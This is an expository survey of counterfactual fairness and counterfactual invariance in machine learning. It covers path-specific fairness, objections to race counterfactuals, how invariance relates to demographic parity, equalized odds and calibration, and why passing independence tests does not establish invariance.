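Ordinary counterfactual fairness counts every influence of A on the prediction as unfair. The usual example of why one might not want this is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. Loftus and colleagues report that Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants. Each department admitted men and women at similar rates, but a larger share of the women applied to the most selective departments. If sex affects the choice of department, then department is a descendant of sex, and a counterfactually fair predictor could not use department except in ways that cancel out the influence of sex.

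Path-specific fairness requires someone to sort the causal paths from A to the decision into fair and unfair ones. It then forbids only the influence along the unfair paths. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, discuss a hiring decision Y that depends on gender A directly and also through job qualifications M. The relevant counterfactual is

Y(a', M(a)),

the decision if gender were a' but the qualifications were what they are under the actual gender a. They find the same idea in a US appeals court's test for employment discrimination, which is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". If every path counts as unfair, the general definition in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness.

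Whether a path counts as fair depends on the case. For a construction job, Nabi and Shpitser would allow gender to affect hiring through a test of physical strength, but not through the applicant's number of children. For an accounting job, they would not allow the strength test either. People can also disagree about a single path. Kusner and colleagues are willing to call the path through department choice in the Berkeley admissions data fair if applicants choose their departments freely. The researchers who first analysed the data thought that socialisation and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields, and on that view the path seems less fair.

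Methods also differ in how much information they keep. Suppose that the best prediction is M + L, where

M = A + U_M and L = A + U_L,

and that only the path through M is unfair. Ordinary counterfactual fairness would reduce the prediction to U_M + U_L. Path-specific fairness permits U_M + L, which keeps the influence of A through L.

Nabi and Shpitser fit a model to the data under the constraint that the effect along unfair paths is close to zero. To predict for a new person, they average over the variables on those paths, so in this example they would lose U_M as well. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct such variables instead of averaging over them. They infer the background term U_M from the person's record, recompute M with A set to a baseline value, and leave L unchanged. With a baseline of 0, this gives U_M + L.

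Both papers tested their methods on the Adult data set, which has records of 48,842 people and a label for whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. In Nabi and Shpitser's unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times as high if her sex and marital status had been as they would be for a man. Constraining this odds ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Dropping the sex variable left accuracy at 82% but did not remove the unfair effect.

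Chiappa and Gillam reached 79.4% with their correction after 15,000 training steps, but only 74.0% after 20,000. They describe the 74.0% as no better than a dummy classifier, which suggests that the 72% is no better either. The result varies with training because they penalise any dependence between the inferred background terms and sex. They argue that the penalty is necessary because an error in the assumed equations can leave traces of A in the inferred terms. Kusner and colleagues had called a similar penalty neither necessary nor sufficient, because only a justified causal mechanism can make the terms fair. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Kusner and colleagues assume that the model is right and the penalty is meant for cases where it is wrong.

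Enforcing fairness only along chosen paths can reduce accuracy much less when there is less unfair influence to remove. On data about criminal defendants in Florida, Nabi and Shpitser treated only the direct path from race to predicted reoffending as unfair. Constraining that path reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while deleting race reduced it to 64.0%. They assumed for illustration that using prior convictions is fair even if race influences them. If convictions partly reflect where police patrol, as in the arrest example, patrol patterns still influence the constrained model's predictions.

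### Does "had this person been of another race" mean anything?

The definitions so far assume that each person has a definite counterpart of another race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that often there is none. They build on the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who thinks that lawyers and social scientists are mistaken when they use causal counterfactuals to identify discrimination. Counterfactual fairness requires changing a person's race while keeping fixed everything that does not depend on it. To do that, one must first say what race is and what would make someone the same person with a different race. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that the method can require an incoherent theory of social categories.

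Philosophers also evaluate counterfactuals by taking the possible worlds where the supposition is true and looking at those most similar to the actual world. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not think this rescues counterfactual fairness, because similarity is vague and different ways of ranking the worlds can make the same statement about a person's race true or false.

Anthis and Veitch (2023) use the definition of counterfactual fairness in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, but they also give an example of its ambiguity. Bob is a Black defendant whose risk assessment draws on where he has lived, his jobs and his arrests. The world in which Bob is White could be one where he was born to White parents, or one where his parents were also born to White parents. His parents might have raised him in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a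 majority-White one. Anthis and Veitch say that the literature has no established answer to which of these worlds to use, and they do not try to supply one.

The choice affects which predictors count as fair. If Bob would have grown up elsewhere, his neighbourhood is a descendant of race, and the lemma does not cover a predictor that uses it. If he would have grown up in the same place, the neighbourhood is a permissible input. Two analysts with the same data and the same definition could therefore disagree about whether a model is fair.

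Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. In their view, "race" in a causal model is shorthand for a combination of more specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. Researchers have intervened on one component, the race an employer perceives, by sending employers identical CVs under names that suggest different races. Loftus and colleagues add that one can read the counterfactual as comparing two hypothetical people who have the same background terms and differ only in how A is set.

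The reply works well for perceived race, where the intervention is clear and the rest of the CV stays the same. It works less well for Bob, because the analyst still has to decide which specific interventions the shorthand covers, which was the original question. The appeal to identical background terms does not settle this either, since what counts as background depends on the model. Still, Kasirzadeh and Smart agree with Loftus and colleagues that anyone who uses these counterfactuals should state their assumptions openly, including their value judgements.

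### Nuisance factors that escape the objection

Kasirzadeh and Smart direct their criticism at social categories and accept that counterfactuals are essential to some causal inferences. Anthis and Veitch call some counterfactuals relatively clear, and formatting is a good candidate for one of these. An editor can turn a bulleted answer into paragraphs without changing the wording, and anyone can compare the two versions to see what else changed. This comparison doesn't require a theory of the answer's identity. The same is true of a photograph's file format, or of the name at the top of a CV if the question is about the name itself.

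Other nuisance factors fall in between. An answer can become longer through repetition, added detail or wordier phrasing, so "the same answer, but longer" is ambiguous until someone specifies the kind of lengthening. A film's genre is closer to the case of race. If a horror film had been a romantic comedy, it would have had a different plot and perhaps a different cast, and little of its review would still apply.

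## Counterfactual invariance and the definitions close to it

An actor's name in a film review is the kind of factor that Veitch and colleagues have in mind. They set out to define what it means for a model to pass a stress test, in which someone changes an irrelevant part of the input and checks whether the prediction changes. In their definition, a predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

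f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) with probability one, for all values z and z' of Z.

As before, X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z been z. A stress test checks whether a model gives the same output for particular pairs X(z) and X(z′), such as a review that opens with "Great shoes!" and the same review with "Bad shoes!" instead. Counterfactual invariance requires the same output for all such pairs. The definition places no condition on the label, so a model that gives every review the same score is counterfactually invariant to any Z.

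### Three parts of the input

Veitch and colleagues avoid having to list every aspect of a text by dividing the input according to its causal links with Z and Y, without saying what the parts consist of. When the input causes the label, the parts are:

- the part unaffected by Z, written X_Z^⊥, which may influence Y;
- the part unrelated to Y, written X_Y^⊥, which Z may influence but which does not influence Y;
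- the part tied to both, written X_{Y∧Z}, which Z influences and which influences Y.

A model might predict a product review's "helpful" votes (Y), with sentiment as the nuisance (Z). The review's topic belongs to the part unaffected by Z if sentiment does not change what the review is about. Words like "great" belong to the part unrelated to Y if readers do not reward a cheerful tone for its own sake. The amount of detail may be tied to both, because a very enthusiastic reviewer might write a more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful.

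If the label Y causes the text, the part of the text unrelated to Y is whatever Y does not influence, and the part tied to both Y and Z is whatever they both influence. In the film-review task, Y is the star rating and Z is the genre, and a model fails the test if replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes its prediction. Suppose that Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres, so that his name depends on both genre and quality. Among reviews that mention him, comedies then have higher ratings than other films, even if genre and rating are unrelated overall. His name is a collider under the d-separation rule, and a model that uses it conditions on it.

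Veitch and colleagues define the part of X unaffected by Z as a variable, computed from X, such that a predictor is invariant exactly when it depends on X only through this variable. It need not be a set of words or a column in a table. They prove that such a variable exists whenever Z is discrete. Their proof uses the set of all versions of an input, X(z) for every z. Changing Z changes which version occurs but not the set. The part unaffected by Z is the information that one could work out from the observed input alone, and also from the set without knowing which version occurred. It includes any feature with no link to either Z or Y, such as the day of the week on which someone posted the review.

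### Individuals, distributions and averages

Researchers use "counterfactual invariance" for several conditions that are easy to mistake for one another. They differ in what has to stay the same when Z changes:

- Individual invariance is the definition above. The prediction stays the same in every case.
- Distributional invariance requires P(f(X(z)) = y | W = w) to equal P(f(X(z')) = y | W = w) for every y, where W is a chosen set of facts about the actual case. Individual predictions may change as long as their distribution among cases with W = w does not.
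- Equality of average effects requires E[f(X) | do(Z = z)] to equal E[f(X) | do(Z = z')]. Only the population average has to stay the same.

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues adopt the distributional version in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* because they consider conditions on single individuals too fine-grained for their setting. If W is empty, their condition compares the whole population under two interventions. Adding facts to W brings the condition closer to a comparison within one case.

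Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how far apart the individual and distributional versions can be. Let Z and U be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the outcome be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

Y = Z ⊕ U.

Half the outcomes are 1 whether one sets Z to 0 or to 1 for everyone, so the distribution does not change, but every individual's outcome flips. Loftus and colleagues give a similar example. Fawkes and Evans add that conditioning on other variables does not help if those variables are independent of Z and U.

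*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) raises the same problem for counterfactual fairness, whose definition it considers ambiguous between an individual and a probabilistic reading. The probabilistic reading requires the difference that the attribute makes to average zero across the values of the background terms, with each value weighted by its probability given the person's record. In the exclusive-or model, the differences are +1 and −1 with equal weights, so they average to zero although neither is zero.

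Equality of averages is weaker still when predictions can take more than two values. For example, a model could score every comedy review 0.5, but score half of those same reviews 0 and the other half 1 if the films had been horror. The average score would be the same under both genres, but the distribution would differ. If predictions are always 0 or 1, the average determines the distribution, so the two conditions are the same.

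The differences matter for testing. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, define invariance as an equality of average predictions when the sensitive attribute changes and all the other factors that produce the image, such as anatomy and noise, stay fixed. They assume that these factors and the attribute completely determine the image, so each average is a single prediction and the condition amounts to individual invariance. Their test is less strict. They use a diffusion model to generate a version of each chest X-ray with a different value of the attribute, such as self-reported race, and compare the two sets of predictions. They suggest comparing binary predictions with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is zero, and continuous predictions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two distributions.

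A model that behaved like the exclusive-or example would change every diagnosis and could still pass. On synthetic benchmarks, the procedure identified 96.1% of biased models and wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones, so it does detect the kinds of bias in those benchmarks. Counting the individual predictions that change would also detect flips that cancel out, but the count would include changes caused by flaws in the generated images.

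### When the conditions coincide

Individual invariance always implies distributional invariance, whatever W contains. Fawkes and Evans prove that the reverse holds if one conditions on the outcome and the actual value of Z. Among cases where Z was z and the outcome was y, the outcome under Z = z is y with certainty. Distributional invariance then requires the outcome under any other value z' also to be y with certainty, which is individual invariance.

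A predictor's output is a function of its input, so conditioning on X fixes f(X), and distributional invariance given X and Z is the same as individual invariance. The definition of counterfactual fairness conditions on exactly X and Z, the person's recorded features and actual protected attribute. For a predictor that computes its output from the record, counterfactual fairness and counterfactual invariance are therefore the same condition. If the predictor uses the protected attribute, as the car insurer's fair formula did, the attribute counts as part of X. Anthis and Veitch define counterfactual fairness directly as f(X(a)) = f(X(a')). *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) proves that counterfactual fairness is also equivalent to the protected attribute having zero "counterfactual causal influence" on the prediction, a measure from outside the fairness literature.

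A predictor can still satisfy one condition but not the other if it adds random noise to its output and draws that noise afresh for each value of A. The two predictions then have the same distribution but are almost never equal. Kusner and colleagues consider a stricter definition that would rule this out, but prefer their own, partly because it is unclear whether such noise would be unfair.

They also state that the two definitions agree whenever the prediction is a deterministic function of U and X. This is true of the predictors that their FairLearning algorithm produces, since those use only background terms and non-descendants of A, but it is not true in general. Let X be a copy of A, let U be an unrecorded coin flip, and let the prediction be X ⊕ U. Given the record, the prediction is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either value of A, but changing A always flips it. The equivalence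 requires that the record alone determine the prediction.

Conditioning on the actual value of Z also matters, though Quinzan and colleagues do not always require it. Suppose that the input is X = Z ⊕ U and the predictor returns X. If we know only that X = 1, then U is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the prediction would be 1 half the time whether we set Z to 0 or to 1. If we also know that Z was 0, then U must be 1, and setting Z to 1 changes the prediction to 0. The condition detects this failure of invariance only if W includes both X and Z. When Quinzan and colleagues apply their definition to fairness, W includes both, because it contains every observed variable except the outcome.

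The order of conditioning and intervening can also cause confusion. *PC-Fairness* (2019) treats the total effect of an attribute and counterfactual fairness as the same quantity, conditioned on different facts about the actual case. The total effect uses no such facts, while counterfactual fairness uses the attribute and all the other features, as they were before the intervention. Selecting cases by a feature's value after the intervention instead compares different people who share that value. As Kusner and colleagues explain, their average predictions can differ even if the predictor is counterfactually fair, like the one that returns U in the model X = A + U.

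### An invariant function of a descendant

Using only non-descendants of Z guarantees invariance, but it is not the only way to achieve it. Fawkes and Evans construct a model with the graph Z → X → Y. Let Z and the noise terms N_X and N_Y be independent coin flips, with

X = 2Z + N_X,

and let Y be N_Y plus 1 if X is even, or N_Y alone if X is odd. When Z is 0, X is 0 or 1. When Z is 1, X is 2 or 3. Changing Z moves X by exactly 2, which cannot turn an even number into an odd one, so Y is the same in every case whatever the value of Z. Y is a descendant of Z and nonetheless invariant to it.

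The same model has a useful invariant predictor whose only input, X, is a descendant of Z. The predictor returns 1 if X is even and 0 otherwise. Whether X is even depends only on N_X, which is not a descendant of Z, so in the three-part split it is the part of the input unaffected by Z. This is also a counterexample to a claim in the supplement by Kusner and colleagues. They say that under the graph of the red-car example, no predictor based on X alone can be fair unless it is constant, because changing A always alters X. In this model, changing Z always alters X but does not alter every function of X.

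This depends on the exact size of the shift. If Z moved X by 1 instead of 2, an invariant predictor would have to give the same output for 0 and 1 (when N_X is 0) and for 1 and 2 (when N_X is 1), so it would be constant. Fawkes and Evans prove that exceptions like the shift by 2 are very rare among discrete models. The example still shows that an arrow from Z to an input means only that Z affects the input somehow, and some of the information in the input may be unaffected.

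### Unaffected by Z or a cause of Y

A developer might try to exclude a nuisance either by using only the part of the input that Z does not affect or by using only causal attributes. A feature can meet one of these restrictions without meeting the other.

Suppose reviewers in the film-review task write "I loved it" whenever they like a film, whatever its genre. Z does not affect the phrase, so an invariant predictor may use it. The phrase is not a causal attribute, because nothing in the text causes the rating.

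The amount of detail in a product review is the opposite case. It is a causal attribute because it helps determine how many readers vote for the review, but the reviewer's sentiment affects it. A predictor restricted to causes may use the amount of detail, while one invariant to sentiment may use only whatever information in it sentiment would leave unchanged.

Excluding the part of the input tied to both the label Y and the nuisance factor Z can waste a lot of information. Veitch and colleagues give an extreme example in which Y and Z are each 0 or 1, and the input is 1 only if both are 1. An input of 1 then proves that Y is 1. But when Y is 1, changing Z from 0 to 1 also changes the input from 0 to 1, so an invariant predictor must return the same output for both inputs. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst judge, for each application, whether an association that runs through this part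 is spurious. Someone who thinks that detail is a legitimate reason to rate a review as helpful could allow sentiment to affect the prediction through detail, much as path-specific fairness allows some effects of a protected attribute. Full invariance to sentiment would then be too strong a requirement.

The two restrictions also require different knowledge. Using only causes requires knowing what determines the label, while invariance requires first choosing a nuisance and then knowing what it affects.

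### Invariance to one nuisance and not another

Correlations in the data are not enough to make that choice. Eisenstein (2022) shows this in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a toy grammar for sentences such as "The pizza was not too greasy", in which the sentiment depends on the verb phrase and the adjective but not on the food. Suppose pizza and sushi are equally common, and 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive but only 20% of those about sushi are. The word "pizza" then predicts positive sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change any sentence's sentiment.

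A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half the positive sentences say "was delicious" and half "was not disappointing", while half the negative ones say "was disappointing" and half "was not delicious". Neither "not" nor "delicious" is correlated with the label on its own, yet adding or removing "not" always reverses the sentiment. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, but in the true label instead of the prediction. A developer who looked for nuisances among the correlated words would find "pizza" in the first data set, but could not tell it apart from a word like "delicious" in ordinary reviews by the correlations alone. Eisenstein concludes that spurious features cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge.

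Once a developer has named one nuisance, invariance to it implies nothing about any other. A sentiment classifier could ignore actors' names completely and still depend on the length of the review. Removing one nuisance can even increase a model's reliance on another. Suppose that two nuisances are the only inputs, and that both share a common cause with the label:

Z_1 = C + E_1, Z_2 = C + E_2 and Y = C + E_Y,

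where C and the noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear predictor is (Z_1 + Z_2)/3. If we require invariance to Z_1, the best linear predictor that remains is Z_2/2, so the weight on Z_2 rises from a third to a half. It rises because Z_2 now has to supply all the information about C, and neither nuisance has any effect on Y.

Z can stand for several factors, but someone has to decide which ones to include. Veitch and colleagues treat a review's score as the nuisance in one of their tasks and point out that the predictor need not also be invariant to the website that the review came from. In other applications, the prediction should ignore the source of the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), for example, uses Veitch and colleagues' definition with the provenance of each record as Z.

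## What invariance implies for the data one can observe

Checking directly that a predictor is counterfactually invariant requires both X(z) and X(z') for the same case, but ordinary data contain only one of them. A set of reviews, for example, doesn't include what the same person would have written in a different mood. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, as in the textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference*.

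More data of the same kind would not supply the missing counterfactuals, because, as *CAFE* (2026) notes, even the exact distribution of the observed data can leave an individual's counterfactual undetermined. One option is to generate them. For text, swapping words works for actors' names, but Veitch and colleagues note that changing the sentiment of a whole document automatically is difficult. For images, *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) describes using a model to generate a version of an image with one variable changed, then penalising any change in the predicted value of that variable's cause. The penalty makes sense only if the assumed causal graph is right.

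Veitch and colleagues instead use the graph to derive a statistical independence that every invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. If the graph is right and a predictor violates this independence, the predictor is not invariant. This check requires no counterfactual pairs, but it requires a value of Z, or at least of a proxy, for each case, so it cannot be used for an unlabelled nuisance with no proxy.

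### Deriving the signatures

The signature is always one of two conditions that were already familiar from research on fairness. Writing ⊥ for "is independent of", they are

- demographic parity, f(X) ⊥ Z: predictions have the same distribution for every value of Z;
- equalized odds, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y: predictions have the same distribution for every value of Z among cases with the same true label.

For a yes-or-no classifier, equalized odds means that the true-positive rate is the same in every group, and so is the false-positive rate.

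An invariant predictor depends on the input only through X_Z^⊥, the part unaffected by Z. If X_Z^⊥ is independent of Z, either marginally or given Y, then so is the prediction. Veitch and colleagues therefore only need to apply the d-separation rule to the paths between X_Z^⊥ and Z.

**Anti-causal data.** When the label causes the input, as a film's rating shapes the text of a review, the only arrow into X_Z^⊥ comes from Y. The association between Y and Z can create two open paths, one through a common cause U and one through inclusion in the data:

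X_Z^⊥ ← Y ← U → Z and X_Z^⊥ ← Y → included ← Z.

Y is not a collider on either path, so conditioning on it blocks both. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy equalized odds, whether the association comes from confounding or selection.

Suppose that "I loved it" appears in 60% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, whatever the genre, and that 70% of the romantic-comedy reviews are positive but only 30% of the horror reviews are. A predictor that depends only on whether a review contains this phrase is invariant to genre. The phrase appears in 45% of the romantic-comedy reviews and 25% of the horror reviews, so the predictor violates demographic parity. Among positive reviews, the phrase appears equally often in both genres.

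**Causal-direction data with confounding.** When the input causes the label, as a product review's text influences its helpful votes, the paths are

X_Z^⊥ → Y ← U → Z and X_Z^⊥ → Y ← X_{Y∧Z} ← Z,

where X_{Y∧Z} is the part of the text tied to both Y and Z. Y is a collider on both paths and blocks them as long as nobody holds it fixed. If there is no selection, an invariant predictor must satisfy demographic parity.

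An invariant predictor need not satisfy equalized odds, because holding Y fixed opens paths that link its predictions to the sentiment Z. Let T be a score for the review's topic, and let Y = T + C and Z = C + E_Z, where T, C and E_Z are independent standard normal variables. A predictor that returns T is invariant to sentiment and independent of it. But among reviews with the same Y, a higher C means a lower T, so the average of T falls by 1/3 for each unit increase in Z. A developer who tested for equalized odds would wrongly conclude that sentiment affects the prediction.

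**Causal-direction data with selection.** If inclusion in the data depends on Y and Z, there is an open path

X_Z^⊥ → Y → included ← Z,

because the data contain only included cases. Demographic parity no longer follows. Holding Y fixed blocks this path, but it would open any path on which Y is a collider, so the derivation needs two further assumptions. There must be no common cause of Y and Z, and the association must be purely spurious, meaning that once Z is known, only the part of X unaffected by Z carries information about Y:

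Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z.

An invariant predictor must then satisfy equalized odds.

For example, suppose that half of all reviews have a useful topic, that 80% of these are helpful and 20% of the others are, and that half of all reviews are cheerful, regardless of topic or helpfulness. The data set includes every review that is cheerful and helpful, every review that is neither, and three sevenths of the rest. Before this selection, a predictor that identifies useful topics labels half the reviews of each sentiment positive. In the data set, the same predictor labels 62% of the cheerful reviews and 38% of the others positive. Among the helpful reviews, it labels 80% positive for both sentiments.

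If causal-direction data has both confounding and selection, invariance implies neither condition. The selection path is open unless we condition on Y, but conditioning on Y opens the path through the common cause.

Whether a task is causal or anti-causal can be a matter of judgement. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* uses equalized odds as a stand-in for unobservable counterfactuals when classifying text from several sources, including clinical notes that may mention drug abuse. If the label stands for the patient's drug use, which influenced the note, the task is anti-causal. If it stands for an annotator's judgement after reading the note, the task is causal, and equalized odds follows only when the association is purely spurious and due to selection. In one of the paper's examples, a site had deliberately sampled notes with many such mentions, which is a form of selection, so equalized odds could be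 right on either reading.

When Z is a protected attribute, the theorem implies that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds, depending on the causal structure. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as the basic requirement and choose between the two group measures based on that structure, but they leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

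### The cost of choosing the wrong condition

Suppose Y = 1 in 70% of cases with Z = 1 and in 30% of cases with Z = 0. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, because its predictions do not vary among cases with the same label. But it violates demographic parity, because it predicts Y = 1 for 70% of one group and 30% of the other.

Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.7 and 0.3. Under demographic parity, a classifier predicts positive for the same share r of each group, so it must be wrong about at least |0.7 − r| of the first group and |r − 0.3| of the second. These add up to at least 0.4 for any r, so at least 20% of all predictions are wrong. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their base rates, whatever the algorithm.

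They also caution that the overall error can be low even when a classifier does badly on a small group. If only 10% of the cases had Z = 0, a classifier with r = 0.7 could be wrong about 40% of that group and right about everyone else, for an overall error of 4%.

With equal groups, a classifier can get down to 20% only by treating them differently. With r = 0.5, for instance, it could reject 20 of every 70 positive cases in one group and accept 20 of every 70 negative cases in the other. This violates equalized odds, so if the data are anti-causal, the classifier is not invariant to Z. A classifier that satisfied both conditions would be useless here. Let a be its share of positive predictions among cases with Y = 1, and b its share among cases with Y = 0. Equalized odds makes a and b the same in both groups, and demographic parity then requires

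0.7a + 0.3b = 0.3a + 0.7b,

so a = b. The prediction carries no information about the label, and half the predictions are wrong. A developer who trains with a penalty for the wrong condition may therefore get a less accurate model without making it any more invariant.

### A rule for other graphs

The graphs so far assume that X_Z^⊥ and Z have no common cause, which Veitch and colleagues consider the main limitation of their work. Suppose half the reviews on a site are of books and half of clothing, and 80% of the book reviews are cheerful but only 50% of the clothing reviews. A predictor gives a high score to any review that discusses a plot, which all the book reviews do and none of the clothing reviews do. Changing a review's tone would not change whether it discusses a plot, so the predictor is invariant to tone. Yet it gives a high score to 62% of the cheerful reviews and 29% of the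 others. Enforcing demographic parity would discard useful information without making the predictor more invariant.

Fawkes and Evans give a rule that covers such cases. A set of variables W is a valid adjustment set for Z and f(X) if averaging over W gives the effect of Z on the prediction:

P(f(X(z)) = y) = Σ_w P(f(X) = y | w, z) P(w).

This is the same kind of averaging that one uses to estimate an effect when the data include the common cause. According to the rule, if f is counterfactually invariant, then

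f(X) ⊥ Z | W for every valid adjustment set W.

The proof compares cases that share the same w but have different values of Z:

P(f(X) = y | w, z')
= P(f(X(z')) = y | w, z')
= P(f(X(z')) = y | w, z)
= P(f(X(z)) = y | w, z)
= P(f(X) = y | w, z).

The first and last steps hold because the observed input is the one that goes with the actual value of Z. The second holds because W is an adjustment set, so once W is fixed, the actual value of Z gives no further information about what the prediction would be under z'. The third follows directly from invariance.

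One can find an adjustment set W from the graph. W must block every path between Z and f(X) that does not follow the arrows forwards from Z, and it must not contain descendants of the variables through which Z affects f(X). In the anti-causal graph, Y alone meets both requirements, and the rule gives equalized odds. In the confounded causal-direction graph, the empty set meets them, and the rule gives demographic parity. In the example of books and clothing, W is the product category, so the rule requires independence only within each category, which the predictor satisfies.

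### When the common cause is unrecorded

If the data omit the common cause, there may be no valid adjustment set, and the graph may imply no independence, though it can still imply an inequality. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) derives one for the question of whether sex affected admission directly, apart from its influence on the choice of department. If there were no hidden common causes and no direct effect, admission would be independent of sex within each department. But applicants' technical skills, for example, could affect both where they apply and whether they get in. Department is then a collider between sex and skill, so comparing men and women within a department can produce an association between sex and admission even if the decisions are fair.

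What remains testable is that, for each department d,

P(applies to d and gets in | woman) + P(applies to d and is rejected | man) ≤ 1,

and the same with the sexes exchanged. To see why, suppose that sex has no direct effect and is unrelated to the background terms. Some share q of applicants of either sex would then get into d if they applied there. The first probability cannot exceed q, and the second cannot exceed 1 − q.

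Bhadane and colleagues tested the inequality on data from Berkeley's six largest departments and found no violation in a million draws from their estimated distribution. They conclude that fairness is undecidable from these data, although a violation would have been evidence of unfairness under their assumptions. The test is also weak here, because the inequality can fail only at a department where the share of women who apply there and the share of men who apply there add up to more than 1, which is unlikely when applicants are spread over six departments.

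### Measurement error and two kinds of selection

Anthis and Veitch extend the correspondence between counterfactual fairness and group measures to a third measure, calibration. Data-mining notes from Carnegie Mellon University define calibration as the requirement that everyone with the same score have the same actual probability of Y = 1, regardless of group, written Y ⊥ A | f(X). Zhao and Gordon reserve the word for a different condition, that a fraction c of the cases with score c are positive.

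Anthis and Veitch assume that the association between A and Y is purely spurious and that A has no common cause with the other variables. They then match three sources of bias with three measures.

**Measurement error corresponds to demographic parity.** Suppose that race does not affect whether people commit crimes but does affect whether the police record them. The recorded label is then a collider between actual offending and race, and it blocks the path from race to X_A^⊥, the part of the record unaffected by race. In that case, the 20% error could lie in the labels rather than the predictor. For example, if 70% of both groups reoffend, but the police record every offence in one group and only three sevenths in the other, the recorded rates are 70% and 30%. A predictor that identified every actual reoffender would satisfy demographic parity. It would disagree with 20% of the recorded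 labels, and each of those labels would be wrong.

**Selection on the label corresponds to equalized odds.** For example, a data set of laboratory tests may over-represent people with a disease and people of high socioeconomic status. The path from X_A^⊥ to A runs through the disease label and inclusion in the data, so holding the label fixed blocks it.

**Selection on predictors goes with calibration.** A bank may have data only on people who chose to be its customers, and that choice may depend on both their finances and their protected attribute. The path is

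A → included ← X_A^⊥ → Y,

so Y is independent of A once X_A^⊥ is fixed. Suppose that customers with good finances repay 90% of the time and the others 50%, and that 80% of the customers in one group have good finances but only 40% in the other. A score based on finances alone is calibrated, because each score goes with the same repayment rate in both groups. It violates demographic parity, and also equalized odds: among customers who repay, 88% of the first group have the high score, against 55% of the second.

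Counterfactual fairness alone does not imply calibration. A bank that gave everyone the same score would be counterfactually fair, but the repayment rate at that score would be 82% in one group and 66% in the other. Calibration follows if the score keeps all the information that X_A^⊥ contains about repayment, as the probability of repayment given X_A^⊥ does.

Anthis and Veitch checked the correspondence on the Adult income data, using a simulated protected attribute A and adding each bias in turn. Their fair predictor averaged an ordinary model's outputs under the two values of A. The table gives the difference between the groups on each measure.

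| Measure | Measurement error | Selection on the label | Selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

For each source of bias, the difference is close to zero only on the measure that the theory predicts. Because the researchers built the biases to match their graphs, this result supports the derivation but gives no evidence about which graph describes a real data set.

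Anthis and Veitch describe each pairing as an equivalence, so a predictor that satisfies the matching group measure would also be counterfactually fair. This equivalence relies on their assumption of faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from d-separation in the graph, and none from causal effects that happen to cancel exactly. The exclusive-or predictor described earlier violates this assumption because it is independent of Z even though changing Z reverses every prediction. Without faithfulness, failing a test can still count against invariance, but passing it does not establish invariance.

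## Why independence in the data does not establish invariance

Fawkes and Evans show that a predictor can pass the independence test without being close to invariant, even when the graph is correct and the data are unlimited.

### Four kinds of case

Suppose a nuisance Z and an outcome Y, such as the output of a yes-or-no classifier, are each 0 or 1, with an arrow from Z to Y and no common cause. For any fixed value of the background term, Y is one of four functions of Z: always 0, always 1, equal to Z, or the opposite of Z. A causal model therefore describes how Y depends on Z by the proportion of cases that follow each function.

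Suppose that Y is 1 in half the cases with Z = 0 and in half the cases with Z = 1, so Y is independent of Z. Let λ be the share of cases in which Y is always 0. When Z = 0, Y is 0 in these cases and in the ones that copy Z, so the copying cases must have a share of ½ − λ. When Z = 1, Y is 0 in the always-0 cases and in the opposite cases, so the opposite cases must also have a share of ½ − λ. That leaves a share of λ for the always-1 cases. The data don't determine λ, which can be anything from 0 to ½.

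| Kind of case | λ = 0 | λ = ¼ | λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is always 0 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Y is always 1 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Y copies Z | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Y is the opposite of Z | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Share of cases that Z does not affect | 0% | 50% | 100% |

All three models produce the same data. Randomizing Z would not distinguish them either, because half the outcomes would be 1 at each value of Z. Setting λ = 0 gives the exclusive-or model again, while setting λ = ½ makes the outcome perfectly invariant.

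The range is narrower when one outcome is rare. If Y is 1 in only 10% of cases for each value of Z, Y can copy Z in at most 10% of cases and be its opposite in at most 10%, so Z has no effect on Y in at least 80%. But this limit comes only from the rarity of the outcome. If a lender approves 10% of the applicants in each of two groups, every approved applicant could still be someone whom the lender would have rejected had they belonged to the other group.

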